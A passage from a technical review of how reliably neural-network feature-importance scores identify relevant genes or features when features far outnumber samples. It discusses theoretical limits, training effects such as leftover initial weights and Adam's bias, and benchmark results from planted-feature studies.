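Completeness requires the score to equal the total change in output, which is 1 in every row, however the network behaves near the patient. Two networks can also behave identically near the patient and have different scores because they differ near the baseline.

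The theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet both conditions. The problem in the table therefore also occurs in networks with many features.

For these methods, no rule based on a feature's score can beat guessing across all networks at predicting whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output, or whether the output responds to it at all. A rule that detects a falling output with at least 90% probability in every network where the output falls must also give a false alarm with at least 90% probability in some network where the output rises. The proof assumes that the networks can represent functions like those in the table and that the baseline lies outside the range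 of changes in question.

This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and tried to predict the change from the scores. Predictions from integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to guessing in almost every case. Saliency, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one patient, sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets. On the three image datasets, every method was close to guessing.

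The theorem does not apply when the network is known to be linear, and the gradient does answer both questions for sufficiently small changes. The theorem concerns scores for one patient, so it doesn't settle how well a global ranking works. A complete score can still be a valid measure of a feature's contribution relative to a baseline, but it is a mistake to read that contribution as a prediction of what would happen if the feature changed. To find that out, an analyst can change the feature and run the network again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. This takes little computation for one gene, but the computation needed to test combinations grows exponentially with the number of genes.

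### Different answers for the same network

Methods often disagree about real networks as well. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5. In *ChaosMining*, Shi, Kan and colleagues (2024) hid small labelled pictures at random positions in images of pure noise and measured how much each method's highest-scoring pixels overlapped with the picture. For the same ResNet50 networks, the overlap was 0.68 for saliency and 0.21 for integrated gradients.

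Sarpong and Commey argue that much of this disagreement is to be expected, because saliency and Kernel SHAP compute different quantities. A conflict points to a fault only if the two methods explain the same output and use the same baseline and way of removing features. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that even a single method can give conflicting scores when the analyst changes its settings.

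Agreement between methods doesn't prove that their scores reflect the model either. In *Feature salience* (2026), most methods gave more importance to a watermark when it was present, and less when the colour encoding was inverted. Whether the watermark was related to the label during training explained at most 3% of the variation in its importance. An analyst comparing several methods would have found them consistent, but mostly because they responded to brightness.

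Small changes to an input can also alter its scores. Ghorbani and colleagues (2019), whose work Adebayo and colleagues cite, showed that an attacker can exploit this to manipulate an explanation. No attacker is needed in the example network. The two nearly identical patients whose slopes differed so much also get very different integrated gradients:

| Patient (x1, x2) | Output | Saliency | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | Shapley values from (0, 0) |
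|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 1) | 1.90 | 3, 1 | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.45, 1.45 |
| (0.35, 1) | 2.00 | 0, 2 | 0, 2.00 | 0.50, 1.50 |

The network's slopes do jump between these two patients, so the saliency scores are faithful to it in both cases. The Shapley values change smoothly, but that doesn't make them more accurate about the slopes. A doctor would still have trouble explaining to two such similar patients why x1 matters for only one of them.

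### A gene that measures only a disturbance

Even a perfectly faithful score can mislead a biologist, as in the case from Kindermans and colleagues where gene B's reading is only the error in gene A's. Write s for tumour growth and d for that error, or disturbance:

x1 = s + d, x2 = d, outcome = s

The network f = x1 − x2 predicts growth perfectly, and no other linear combination does, since any other weights would leave some of the disturbance in or change the scale of s. Now let s and d be independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1:

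| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute slope | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, for a patient with s = 1 and d = 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Permutation importance (squared error) | 4 | 2 |
| LOCO (squared error) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with growth | 0.71 | 0 |

Every score gives x2 substantial credit, although x2 alone contains no information about growth. The credit is justified because the best prediction without gene B has an error of 0.5 instead of 0, so a hospital designing a test should measure both genes.

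Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading. Haufe and colleagues list saliency, LRP, integrated gradients, Shapley values, LIME and permutation importance among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses the same two-feature case and notes that such methods do not distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, a variable that influences both the features and the outcome.

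Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If someone alters only the reading for gene B, the model's output, x1 − x2, changes by the same amount. But across real patients, the output is unrelated to gene B, because the disturbance is present in both readings and the subtraction removes it.

Training on different data could also produce the same network. Suppose that in a second hospital the two genes vary independently, gene A speeds up growth, and gene B slows it, so that growth equals x1 − x2. A network trained there could learn the same function as before. The slopes would be identical, and so would the integrated gradients for any given patient and baseline. The permutation importance of gene B would be 2 in both hospitals, even though the gene's correlation with growth is 0 in the first and −0.71 in the second.

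Even a perfectly faithful score cannot distinguish the two hospitals if it is computed from the function alone. It can show that the network subtracts gene B's reading from gene A's. The analyst needs the patients' data to find out whether gene B is associated with growth, and a laboratory intervention to find out whether it affects growth. Silencing gene B would speed up tumour growth in the second hospital's patients but have no effect on it in the first's.

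## Why few samples and many features distort the scores

When genes outnumber patients, the training data determine only a small part of a network's weights. Much of the rest comes from the random initialization or from chance patterns among the few patients.

### Starting weights that training never changes

Plain gradient descent can change the first layer only in certain directions. Let w_k be the list of p weights leading into hidden unit k, and x_s the list of patient s's p readings. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to these weights is

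∂loss/∂w_k = (1/n) · Σ_s e_s · b_sk · x_s

Here e_s is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for patient s, and b_sk is the slope of that output with respect to the weighted sum entering unit k. Both are single numbers, so each training step just adds some multiple of each patient's readings to w_k. However long training lasts, the result has the form

w_k(end) = w_k(start) + Σ_s a_sk · x_s

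where each a_sk is a single number.

A linear model with two genes and one patient shows how the random starting weights alone can decide which gene ranks first. Both of the patient's readings are 1, and so is the outcome, so any two weights that sum to 1 fit perfectly. Because the readings are equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. If the weights start at (0.5, −0.3), it adds 0.4 to each and stops at (0.9, 0.1). If they start at (−0.3, 0.5), it stops at (0.1, 0.9). The two resulting models make the same prediction for this patient but rank the genes in opposite orders.

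Suppose a study has 48 patients and 22,284 genes. Training changes a unit's weights only by combinations of the 48 patients' readings, so the weights can move in at most 48 of 22,284 independent directions. In the remaining directions, of which there are at least 22,236, the weights keep their starting values. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call these directions the frozen subspace. Each direction is a weighted mixture of genes, so training changes nearly every gene's weight but leaves most of its random starting value in place.

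Connection-weight and gradient scores both contain these leftovers, because Olden's score and the saliency score are weighted sums of the first-layer weights and so include the same weighted sums of the starting values. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023), which studies why tiny changes to an input can flip a network's answer, derives a minimum size for this part of the gradient. It covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer in which only the first-layer weights are trained. With standard starting weights and half the hidden units on, the bound implies that the frozen part of the gradient for 48 patients and 22,284 genes almost certainly has a length of at least 0.5. Spread over all the genes, this gives a typical slope of at least 0.003 per gene.

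The usual checks do not reveal the problem. The frozen directions are at right angles to every training patient's readings, so the leftover weights do not affect the training loss. If the baseline is zero or the average training patient, these weights raise some genes' integrated-gradients scores and lower others', but the errors sum to zero for any training patient, so the scores still pass the completeness check.

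Accuracy on new patients may not reveal the leftover starting weights either. If the genes are independent, a new patient's readings lie mostly in directions where training left the weights unchanged, so the leftover weights add noise to the prediction. Consistent with this, *Minnorm training* (2018) reports that test error under plain gradient descent grows with the size of the starting weights. But if the genes are strongly correlated, new patients look much like combinations of the old ones, and the network can predict well even though its scores still contain the leftover weights.

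### Weight decay, smaller starting weights and Adam

Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of η and a penalty of λ, Melamed and colleagues show that the share of the starting weights that survives T steps in the frozen directions is

(1 − ηλ)^T

The effect of weight decay depends heavily on the training settings. With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.1 leaves less than 0.01% of the starting weights, while a learning rate of 0.001 leaves 90%. An analyst who reports using weight decay may therefore have left most of the starting weights in place.

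Smaller starting weights are a more direct remedy, since what remains of them after training shrinks in proportion. Advani and Saxe conclude that low error on new data requires small starting weights when features outnumber samples. In experiments with three-layer networks, Melamed and colleagues found that smaller first-layer starting weights made the outputs much less sensitive to changes outside the directions covered by the data, but barely affected sensitivity to changes within them.

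Many analysts train with Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running measure of how large that weight's recent gradients have been:

w_j ← w_j − η · m_j / √q_j

Here m_j is a running average of the gradient for weight j, and q_j is a running average of the squared gradient. Because each weight has its own divisor, the steps are no longer combinations of the patients' readings, and the frozen subspace disappears. But the division causes the changes in those directions and adds no information about the genes. In the first step, every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount, however closely its gene tracks the outcome.

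*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which this equal treatment lasts throughout training. The outcome is 1 or −1, and the first feature equals the outcome. Two more features are always 1. Each sample with outcome 1 also has one feature of its own, and each sample with outcome −1 has five. These features are 1 for that sample and 0 for all others. With 60 positive and 40 negative samples, there are 263 features, and only the first is useful for predicting the outcomes of new samples.

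Starting from zero, gradient descent gives the useful feature a weight of 0.97 and no other feature a weight larger than 0.013. Adam gives all 263 features a weight of size 0.25. The model trained with Adam fits the training data equally well but predicts 1 for every new sample, and all 263 features would tie in a ranking by weight size.

Wilson and colleagues proved that Adam gives all features in a linear model weights of equal size whenever such weights, each with the sign of its feature's correlation with the outcome, reproduce the training outcomes up to a common factor. This condition is strict, but it nearly holds when there are many more independent genes than patients. With 48 patients and 22,284 independent genes, equal-sized weights would miss the training outcomes by only about 6%. Adam should therefore give most genes weights of similar size if it starts from zero and uses all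 the patients at every step.

The batch size, the number of patients used for each training step, can also change the feature rankings. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) reports that when a linear model can perfectly separate yes-or-no outcomes, Adam approaches the solution that keeps the largest weight small, whereas gradient descent approaches the one that keeps the sum of squared weights small. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, found that this result depends on using the full dataset at each step. With one sample per step, Adam reaches the same solution as gradient descent on some datasets and a different one on others. Two laboratories using Adam may therefore get different rankings because their batch sizes differ.

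### How much weight the true genes receive

Suppose the analyst avoids leftovers entirely by fitting a linear model from a start of zero. When p exceeds n, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, because this is the only exact fit that is a combination of the patients' readings. If X is the table of readings, with one row per patient, and y is the list of outcomes, the weights are

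ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Let the genes be independent and standardised. Each entry of XXᵀ compares two patients by multiplying their readings gene by gene and adding up the products. A patient compared with himself gives about p, while two different patients give only about √p in either direction. If p is much larger than n, XXᵀ is therefore close to p times the identity matrix, and the weight of gene j simplifies to

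ŵ_j ≈ (1/p) · Σ_s x_sj · y_s

This is proportional to the gene's correlation with the outcome among the training patients. In this setting, ranking the genes by their weights gives almost the same list as ranking them by correlation, which requires no model.

Now let the outcome be the sum of k true genes, each with an effect of 1, plus noise with variance σ². For a true gene, the sum over patients contains its own squared readings, which add up to about n. Its weight is therefore

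true gene: about n/p

With 100 patients and 10,000 genes, that is 0.01, so the model has shrunk an effect of 1 by a factor of 100. For an irrelevant gene, the sum has an average of zero, but it varies because the gene matches the outcome by chance in some patients. The outcome's variance is k + σ², so the typical size of the weight is

irrelevant gene: about √(n·(k + σ²)) / p

With five true genes and little noise, this is 0.0022. A true gene's weight is more than four times as large, but it has to compete with the largest of nearly 10,000 random weights. The largest of p normally distributed numbers is roughly √(2·ln p) times their typical size, or 4.3 times for p = 10,000. The true genes therefore come out on top only if

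n > 2·(k + σ²)·ln p

For n = 100 and p = 10,000, k + σ² can be at most 5.4, which allows about five true effects if there is little noise. Equivalently, a gene must explain at least 18% of the variation in the outcome. With 48 patients and 22,284 genes, it must explain at least 42%.

The formula also gives the approximate number of patients needed when σ² = 1:

| True effects | 10,000 genes | 100,000 genes |
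|---|---|---|
| 5 | 111 | 138 |
| 20 | 387 | 484 |
| 40 | 755 | 944 |

Measuring ten times as many genes raises the requirement by only a quarter, whereas having eight times as many genes with true effects raises it almost sevenfold. This is because the model captures so little of each effect that nearly all the variation caused by the other genes remains as noise, which obscures the gene in question. A trait that depends on hundreds of genes with small effects is therefore a much harder case than one with a few strong causes, even if the number of measured genes is the same.

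Wang and Leng (2015), in *High-dimensional Ordinary Least-squares Projection for Screening Variables*, proposed ranking features by these smallest weights. They argued that the weights need not be accurate as long as the true features have the largest ones. They proved that, as n grows, the probability that every true feature outranks every irrelevant one approaches 1, even if p grows exponentially with n. The proof assumes that the true effects are not too small or too numerous and that the features are not too strongly correlated. The result supports the logarithm in the formula above but doesn't guarantee success with 50 or 100 patients.

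### Where the approximation fails

The formula is only a rough guide, even for linear models. A true gene's weight also varies by chance, by about a quarter in the example with five genes. Near the threshold, some true genes will therefore rank below the irrelevant genes with the largest weights. Reliably ranking all five at the top takes more patients.

The calculation also assumes that p is much larger than n. When the two are close, the patients hardly differ in some directions. To fit the noise in their outcomes, the model needs very large weights in those directions. Advani and Saxe show that the resulting error is proportional to σ²/λ, where λ is now the variation between patients in a given direction. They also find that overtraining is worst when the number of samples equals the number of weights. Stopping early helps because gradient descent learns the directions with little variation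 last.

Random starting weights distort the scores further. If each weight starts with a typical size of 1/√p, a common choice, then with 10,000 genes the part that training leaves unchanged has a typical size of 0.01. This is as large as a true gene's learned weight and several times as large as the weights produced by chance correlations. About a third of the irrelevant genes would then have weights larger than 0.01, so the five true genes would be lost among some 3,000 others. If the starting weights were ten times smaller, they would have little effect on the ranking.

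For nonlinear networks, the first derivation still holds exactly if the first layer connects every input to every hidden unit and training uses plain gradient descent without weight decay, but the second derivation no longer holds. As the hidden units change during training, a network may concentrate on useful genes more than the linear formula allows, but it may also need to find genes that have no linear effect. In the example network, x1 is uncorrelated with the output if the inputs are independent and symmetric around zero, so the linear calculation would treat it as irrelevant. A network can detect x1 only through its combination with x2, and 10,000 genes form about 50 million pairs. The natural logarithm of that number is 17.7, compared with 9.2 for single genes, so chance matches are a greater problem. Advani and Saxe found in simulations that their conclusions from linear models carried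 over well to nonlinear networks, but they measured prediction error, not rankings.

### Learners that cannot favour single genes

Most standard networks also have no built-in bias toward explanations that involve only a few genes. A rotation of the data replaces the p genes with p weighted mixtures of genes that preserve the distances between patients. A learning method is rotation-invariant if its predictions stay the same when the training data and the new patients' data are both rotated in the same way.

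A network with a fully connected first layer is rotation-invariant under plain gradient descent if its starting weights favour no direction, as with independent normal values of equal variance. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) explains why. The data enter the network only through the weighted sums in the first layer. Rotating the data rotates the gradients, and therefore the weights, in the same way, so these sums do not change. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) notes that the later layers can have any structure, provided their updates depend on the data only through these sums.

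For such a network, an outcome that depends on one gene is no easier to learn than one that depends on a mixture of all 22,284, because a rotation turns one problem into the other. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, used this fact to prove a lower limit on the number of samples a rotation-invariant learner needs. For every such learner, there is a problem in which the answer depends only on whether one feature exceeds a threshold, but keeping the error rate at or below ε requires a number of samples proportional to p/ε. The proof takes a linear problem already known to need that many samples and rotates it until only one feature matters.

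A sparsity penalty can remove this limitation. Ng proved that logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero, needs a number of samples that grows only with the logarithm of p. If p rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, a requirement proportional to ln p doubles, while one proportional to p grows a thousandfold. In Ng's simulations with 100 training samples and one relevant feature, logistic regression with an L1 penalty had a very low error even with 1,000 features. With an L2 penalty, which penalizes squared weights and preserves rotation invariance, the error rapidly approached 50%, the same as guessing, as the number of features grew.

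Later work extended the limit to data with more samples than features. Warmuth and colleagues showed that when the outcome equals one feature plus noise of variance 1, and there are twice as many samples as features, any rotation-invariant method has an avoidable error of at least about a third of the feature's variance. For yes-or-no outcomes, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, proved that the avoidable loss of such methods is at least of order (p − 1)/n, where p is the number of features and n the number of samples. A simple method that favours sparse solutions reduces this loss to order s·ln p/n, where s is the number of relevant features. With 10,000 patients, 1,000 genes and five relevant genes, the two losses are 0.1 and 0.0035, ignoring constant factors.

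The simple method replaces each weight with a product of two trained numbers, u_j·v_j. The gradient for u_j is then proportional to v_j, and vice versa, so pairs that are already large grow faster and the rest stay near zero. Adam also treats each feature separately and so is not rotation-invariant, but Warmuth and colleagues found that its path curves away from sparse solutions and that it learns the noise before the signal.

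These limits apply to prediction error, and a model can predict badly but still rank genes well. For example, with 100 patients, 10,000 genes and five true effects without noise, the smallest-weights model's predictions for new patients have a correlation of only about 0.1 with the true outcomes, because thousands of small irrelevant weights together affect the predictions more than the five useful ones. Yet those five weights may still be the largest. Ng's theorem is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that every gene-expression dataset is this hard. It does show that ordinary training can't be relied on to discover that only a few genes matter.

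Analysts can build that assumption into a network by penalising its input weights. LassoNet, for example, gives each feature a direct linear weight θ_j, applies an L1 penalty to it, and limits the feature's first-layer weights to a multiple of |θ_j|. A feature whose θ_j reaches zero therefore drops out of the network. *Error Controlled Feature Selection for Ultrahigh Dimensional and Highly Correlated Feature Space* (Ganguli, Todem and Maiti, 2022) uses LassoNet after a first screening step for data with far more features than samples. Such a penalty changes the training, so an analyst who has only a finished network to explain cannot use it.

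### Many models that fit equally well

Small datasets can support many sparse models, so even a sparsity penalty doesn't make the answer unique in practice. A linear model can normally fit 48 outcomes exactly using any 48 genes. The study's 22,284 genes could therefore yield 464 models that fit the training data perfectly and have no genes in common. A network is even more flexible and can fit the outcomes of a few dozen patients using only decoys.

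Testing on held-out patients rules out some of these models, but not many. If the study sets aside 12 patients for testing, one extra correct prediction raises the accuracy by about eight percentage points. A model based on the true genes and one based on their correlates could easily have the same accuracy.

Networks with similar accuracy on a large test set can still use their inputs differently. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compares networks trained on seven standard datasets with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and the related method RMSProp. All three methods gave similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but the networks trained with SGD were far more accurate on altered inputs. Ma and colleagues traced part of the difference to fine image patterns that they could remove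 from the training data with almost no effect on accuracy. They argue that training requires a network to use the relevant information correctly but hardly restricts what it does with the rest. Importance scores for the irrelevant features can therefore differ greatly between equally accurate networks.

Averaging over several networks removes only some of this arbitrariness. In the linear example with 100 patients and 10,000 genes, averaging the signed weights from 50 random starts would reduce the leftovers from 0.01 to about 0.0014. The chance correlations of about 0.002 would remain, because all 50 models are trained on the same 100 patients. A second set of 50 models would produce a similar ranking, with many of the same irrelevant genes near the top.

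## How often the scores find features known to matter

Leftover starting weights and chance correlations can push irrelevant features up a ranking, but the calculations so far don't show how often this happens in trained networks. To find out, researchers plant features that determine or are correlated with the outcome among irrelevant ones, then count how many planted features reach the top of the ranking.

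### Rings and XOR among decoys

Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, ran the most direct test on small samples. They generated datasets of 1,000 samples with between 2 and 2,048 features, each uniform between 0 and 1. Only a few features determined a yes-or-no label. In the ring dataset, the label is 1 if the point (x1, x2) lies in a ring around the centre of the unit square. In the XOR (exclusive or) dataset, the label is 1 if exactly one of x1 and x2 is above 0.5. The other features are decoys.

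In both datasets, neither true feature has a linear correlation with the label. Each feature in the ring dataset still helps predict the label on its own. For example, a point with x1 below 0.03 is too close to the edge of the square to lie in the ring, so its label is always 0. In the XOR dataset, x1 alone is no help, because half the labels are 1 whatever its value. Two harder datasets combine the patterns. One labels a sample 1 if it shows either pattern, and the other adds two more features whose sum can also produce a label of 1.

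The networks had two hidden layers of 16 units, and training ended when the loss on held-out samples stopped falling. Passemiers and colleagues then applied ten post-hoc scores and ranked the features by mean absolute local score. For a dataset with p true features, they recorded the percentage of those features that ranked in the top p, and averaged this over all the dataset sizes. The smallest size contains no decoys, so any ranking gets 100% there. Over all sizes, a random ranking would average 18% on both the ring and XOR.

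| Ranking method | Ring | XOR | Ring or XOR | Ring, XOR or sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 |
| Saliency | 31.8 | 57.6 | 34.6 | 53.9 |
| Gradient times input | 34.1 | 57.6 | 34.2 | 54.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 30.3 | 56.8 | 34.2 | 53.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 31.8 | 57.6 | 34.2 | 54.2 |
| Shapley sampling | 33.3 | 55.3 | 32.9 | 52.8 |
| Permutation | 30.3 | 57.6 | 33.3 | 52.5 |
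| Random forest | 100 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 |

The random forest here is a collection of 500 decision trees. Each tree repeatedly picks the feature and threshold that best separate the labels, and a feature's importance is the total improvement from its splits. On the ring, a split near the edge of x1's range immediately improves the separation, so the forest found both true features even among 2,046 decoys. On XOR, no single split on a true feature improves the separation, so a tree is as likely to start with any given decoy as with a true feature.

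LassoNet, the network with an L1 penalty on each feature's direct weight, sets the strength of that penalty by checking predictions on held-out samples. It found both XOR features at every size up to 512 but neither at 1,024 or 2,048. It did much better than the post-hoc scores on XOR but only slightly better on the ring.

For the post-hoc scores, the XOR average of 57.6% is about what perfect recovery at six of the eleven sizes (up to 64 features) and none at the larger sizes would give. The ring average of 31.8% is equivalent to perfect recovery at only three and a half sizes.

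### Why all ten scores failed together

The ten post-hoc scores ranged from 29.5% to 34.1% on the ring and from 55.3% to 57.6% on XOR. These differences are small for methods that compute such different quantities, most likely because the methods all explained the same poor networks. With more than 32 features, the networks' predictions on the ring were close to chance, and even a perfectly faithful score can't reveal a pattern that the network hasn't learned.

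Passemiers and colleagues also trained networks on decoys alone, without early stopping. With 64 decoys, a network could fit all 1,000 random labels. That network has 1,329 weights and biases, more than one per sample, and with 2,048 features it would have about 33,000. Even after a 12-hour search over settings such as depth, width and learning rate, the networks reached an AUROC of only 0.570 on the ring and 0.576 on XOR. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive sample above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

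The data contained enough information to find the XOR features. The product of the two features, after subtracting 0.5 from each, has a correlation of about −0.75 with the label. Among the 2.1 million possible pairs of 2,048 features, the best decoy pair would reach a correlation of only about ±0.17 by chance. An exhaustive search over pairs would therefore have found the XOR features, although gradient descent did not find them.

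In a fifth dataset, seven features caused the outcome and another 74 were related to it only indirectly. Nine of the ten post-hoc scores placed an average of 14.3% of the causes, or one of the seven, in their top seven features. The tenth, permutation, averaged slightly less, and random forests averaged 21.4%. Passemiers and colleagues concluded that no method was clearly better than the others at telling causes from indirect correlates.

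### Eleven real datasets

The ranking of methods changed on real data. Passemiers and colleagues used 11 datasets, including one with 800 samples and 100,000 features. Five came from a feature-selection competition, and for these only the number of relevant features is public, not which ones they are. The researchers therefore kept that number of top-ranked features, trained a random forest on them, and measured its accuracy. For the other six datasets, they kept the top-ranked half.

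Random forests had the best average rank among the 21 methods (6.3), followed by LassoNet (7.2) and gradient times input (7.5). Saliency averaged 11.0. Third place is weak evidence for gradient times input, because most of the differences in score were tiny. On one competition dataset, every method scored either 0.994 or 0.995. When thousands of features are kept, many different selections predict equally well. The test also used a random forest to evaluate the selections, which may favour features selected by random forests.

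The exception was Madelon, a dataset with only 20 relevant features. The features selected by the random forest and LassoNet scored 0.965 and 0.950, while those selected by the ten post-hoc scores all fell between 0.60 and 0.66. When only a few features could be kept, the post-hoc rankings again did much worse.

Passemiers and colleagues caution that their results may depend on their datasets, which they deliberately made difficult, and that the best architecture for a real dataset is unknown in advance. To save computing time, they didn't average scores over several networks or repeatedly remove weak features and retrain, so their results describe an ordinary analysis with one modest network rather than the best that networks could do.

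### Planted variants in a study of height

Reynolds and Pan obtained much better recovery with far more features. Their networks predicted height from about 553,000 DNA variants in roughly 300,000 people. Among these variants were 400 artificial ones, 100 of each of four types:

- Additive variants shift height by the same amount for each copy a person carries.
- Dominant variants have their full effect with one copy.
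- Recessive variants have an effect only with two copies.
- Interacting variants have an effect only in combination with a partner.

Reynolds and Pan created the planted variants by generating genotypes that correlated with people's measured heights, so the variants track height without causing it. The target correlations ranged from 0.018 to 0.070, which means even the strongest variant explained only about half a percent of the variation in height.

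Every method ranked all 100 additive variants in the top 1%. For the other variant types, the table gives the fraction that reached the top 1% and an estimate of precision. A random ranking would put a fraction of 0.01 in the top 1%. Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT differed from integrated gradients by at most 0.01.

| Method | Dominant | Recessive | Interacting | Precision, top 1% | Precision, top 10% |
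|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Saliency with SmoothGrad | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Linear test of each variant | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | not measured | not measured |

The networks found all 100 additive variants, but these were easy to detect. With about 260,000 people in the training set, a chance correlation is typically about 0.002, and the weakest planted correlation was nine times as large. A standard linear test of one variant at a time also found all 100. The networks did better on the interacting variants, finding a fifth of them, while the linear test found none.

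Recall for the planted recessive variants may have been low partly because stronger real variants, rather than noise, outranked them. Height depends on thousands of real variants, and the top 1% contained only 5,530 variants.

### Estimating precision with decoys

Precision is the fraction of top-ranked features that are truly associated with the outcome. Reynolds and Pan couldn't calculate it directly because nobody knows every variant that is associated with height. Instead, they trained a separate network on the real variants plus an equal number of decoys, which they made by shuffling genotypes among people. If irrelevant real variants reach the top as often as decoys do, the number of decoys there estimates the number of irrelevant real variants:

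precision = 1 − (decoys in the top K) / (real variants in the top K)

In this network, the top 1% contained 11,703 features. Saliency's precision of 0.92 corresponds to about 900 decoys and 10,800 real variants, so roughly 900 of the real variants were probably irrelevant too. The top 10% contained about 39,000 decoys and 78,000 real variants, which puts the precision near one half, so a researcher who studied those real variants would spend about half the effort on irrelevant ones.

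This estimate counts any variant associated with height as correct, even one that is only inherited with a nearby causal variant. Shuffling also removes the decoys' associations with the real variants. Reynolds and Pan suggest that knockoffs, artificial features that preserve these associations, could be a better comparison.

### Why plain saliency did best

Reynolds and Pan combined recall, precision and stability into one score by taking their geometric mean. Saliency scored highest, at 0.66. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP scored about 0.53, or 0.64 with SmoothGrad. Their smoothed versions had slightly higher overall recall than saliency (0.61 against 0.59), but saliency had higher precision.

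SmoothGrad raised recall by 0.16 and precision by 0.06 on average across the four methods, but almost all of this gain came from the three that use a baseline. The baseline was the most common genotype, and in these three methods only people whose genotype differs from the baseline contribute to a variant's global score. Only 10–14% of people carried a given dominant planted variant. A real variant with two equally common versions differs from the baseline in half the population, so it has a large advantage.

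Adding noise moves everyone's input slightly away from the baseline, so people with the common genotype also get a score that depends on the slope. This probably explains why smoothing brought the other three methods closer to saliency but left saliency unchanged. Passemiers and colleagues found identical averages for SmoothGrad and saliency on both the ring and XOR. The evidence therefore supports SmoothGrad as a fix for certain baseline methods, but not as a general improvement.

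### Tests with fewer irrelevant features

Suwa and colleagues, who proposed the trainable layer in front of a frozen network, reported near-perfect recovery on smaller problems. On an XOR dataset with 50 yes-or-no features and 500 samples, their network classified 99.9% of test samples correctly, and their method ranked the two true features highest in every round of cross-validation. Passemiers and colleagues' networks also handled XOR with a few dozen features.

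A second artificial dataset had 3,000 samples and 100 features, 30 of which were informative. Integrated gradients (with and without SmoothGrad), DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP and ablation placed 96–99% of the informative features in the top 30. The new layer placed 91% there, and an earlier version that trains together with the network placed all of them. A random ranking would place 30%.

Suwa and colleagues also computed importance scores for TabPFN, a pretrained network that takes a whole training table as input. Kernel SHAP and the new layer each placed about 29 of the 30 informative features in their top 30. Post-hoc scores can therefore work on a pretrained network, but the data had 30 samples per feature, so this result doesn't test the high-dimensional case.

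The liver dataset had 48 patients and 22,284 genes. Because the correct genes were unknown, Suwa and colleagues weighted the genes by their scores and measured how well the patients separated into clusters by diagnosis. On a scale from −1 to 1, the new layer reached 0.67 and the standard post-hoc methods reached 0.17 to 0.20. But a layer trained on diagnoses could also separate these patients well using genes that match their diagnoses by chance, so this result isn't evidence that the layer found the correct genes.

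ChaosMining, a benchmark by Shi and colleagues, tests more directly how recovery depends on the network's accuracy. Its default tabular dataset has 10,000 samples and 100 irrelevant features, and the outcome is a known function of a few other features. Shi and colleagues varied one setting at a time, such as the number of samples or irrelevant features. Recovery rose and fell with accuracy for all four scores they tested, and saliency generally recovered the most.

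In the image experiment, two architectures classified 10% of images correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes. Every importance score for these networks had an overlap of about 0.02 or less with the hidden pictures.

Even when a network is accurate, the choice of score can matter a great deal. Shi and colleagues also hid speech in one of ten audio channels and filled the others with recordings of rainforest animals. For a network that recognised 76% of the spoken words, saliency had a recovery score of 0.81 and integrated gradients had 0.44. Shi and colleagues suggest that the zero baseline and the unrealistic inputs along the path lowered the result for integrated gradients. The choice of score mattered much less for the networks that had failed to learn the ring.

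### Sample size, effect type and accuracy

The number of features per sample, p/n, doesn't by itself explain why the results differ. The ratio was about 2 in both the height study and the largest datasets of Passemiers and colleagues, yet the networks in the height study recovered every additive variant.

| Dataset | Features | Samples | p/n | Planted features | Recovery by post-hoc scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
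| Suwa and colleagues, XOR | 50 | 500 | 0.1 | one pair that fully determines the label | complete |
| Suwa and colleagues, 30 informative features | 100 | 3,000 | 0.03 | 30 features | 91–99% |
| Passemiers and colleagues, ring | 2–2,048 | 1,000 | 0.002–2 | one pair that fully determines the label | 30–34% on average |
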